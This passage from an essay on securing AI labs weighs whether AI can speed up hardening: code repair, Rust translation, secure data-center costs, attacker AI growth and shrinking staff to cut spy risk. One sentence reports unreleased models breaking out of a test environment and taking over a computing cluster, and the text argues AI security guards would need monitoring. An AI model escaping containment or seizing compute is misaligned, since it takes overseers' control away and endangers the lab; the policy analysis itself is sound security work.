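The calculation leaves out hackers. An attacker who takes over an honest employee's account gets that employee's access, as Hacktron did at OpenAI. Reducing access also helps against hackers, because it leaves fewer accounts worth taking over. Even a spy with access may fail to steal anything. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve the most sensitive actions, and a lab could adopt that rule within weeks.

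### Whether AI could speed up the work

The best argument against the pessimists is that AI can now do some of the work that earlier governments had to do entirely with people. Models can search code for flaws, write repairs and watch a network continuously. IFP recommends a three-year national effort to find and fix weaknesses in widely used open-source software. It also proposes using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors, before 2030. These proposals address the old software that makes labs so different from Los Alamos. AI could also do the slow investigative work that companies now usually pay for only after a break-in.

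AI would speed up some parts of hardening much more than others. Even if a lab's models could repair all of its code in a month, the lab would still need secure buildings, trustworthy chips, vetted staff and a government willing to approve them. Money is not the main obstacle to starting, since IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small secure data center and $277–345 million for a larger one. Both would run finished models rather than train new ones.

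Attackers have AI as well. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. If that continued through Dean's 12 months of hardening, those abilities would grow more than fivefold before the work was finished, and the lab's defenses would have to withstand them. A lab does have the advantage of using its newest model before anyone else can. But an attacker can exploit a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while the lab has to test and install a repair before it offers any protection.

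A lab that relies on AI for its security must give the AI wide access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants could reveal restricted research to unauthorized employees, and at level 4 they would ban assistants that run outside the lab's own systems. IFP reports that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. An AI system assigned to guard the weights would need monitoring, much as Groves's bodyguards also watched the scientists they protected.

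AI might help most by reducing the number of people who need access. If models do more of the research, a lab could run its most sensitive project with 30 people instead of 200. If 1 in 1,000 people were a spy, the chance of having at least one in the group would fall from 18% to 3%. But the models best able to replace researchers and repair the lab's defenses are also the ones most worth stealing, and a lab that waits for them must train them behind its existing defenses. Labs could start the software repairs now with the models they have, and governments could start constructing buildings and running background checks without waiting for AI.
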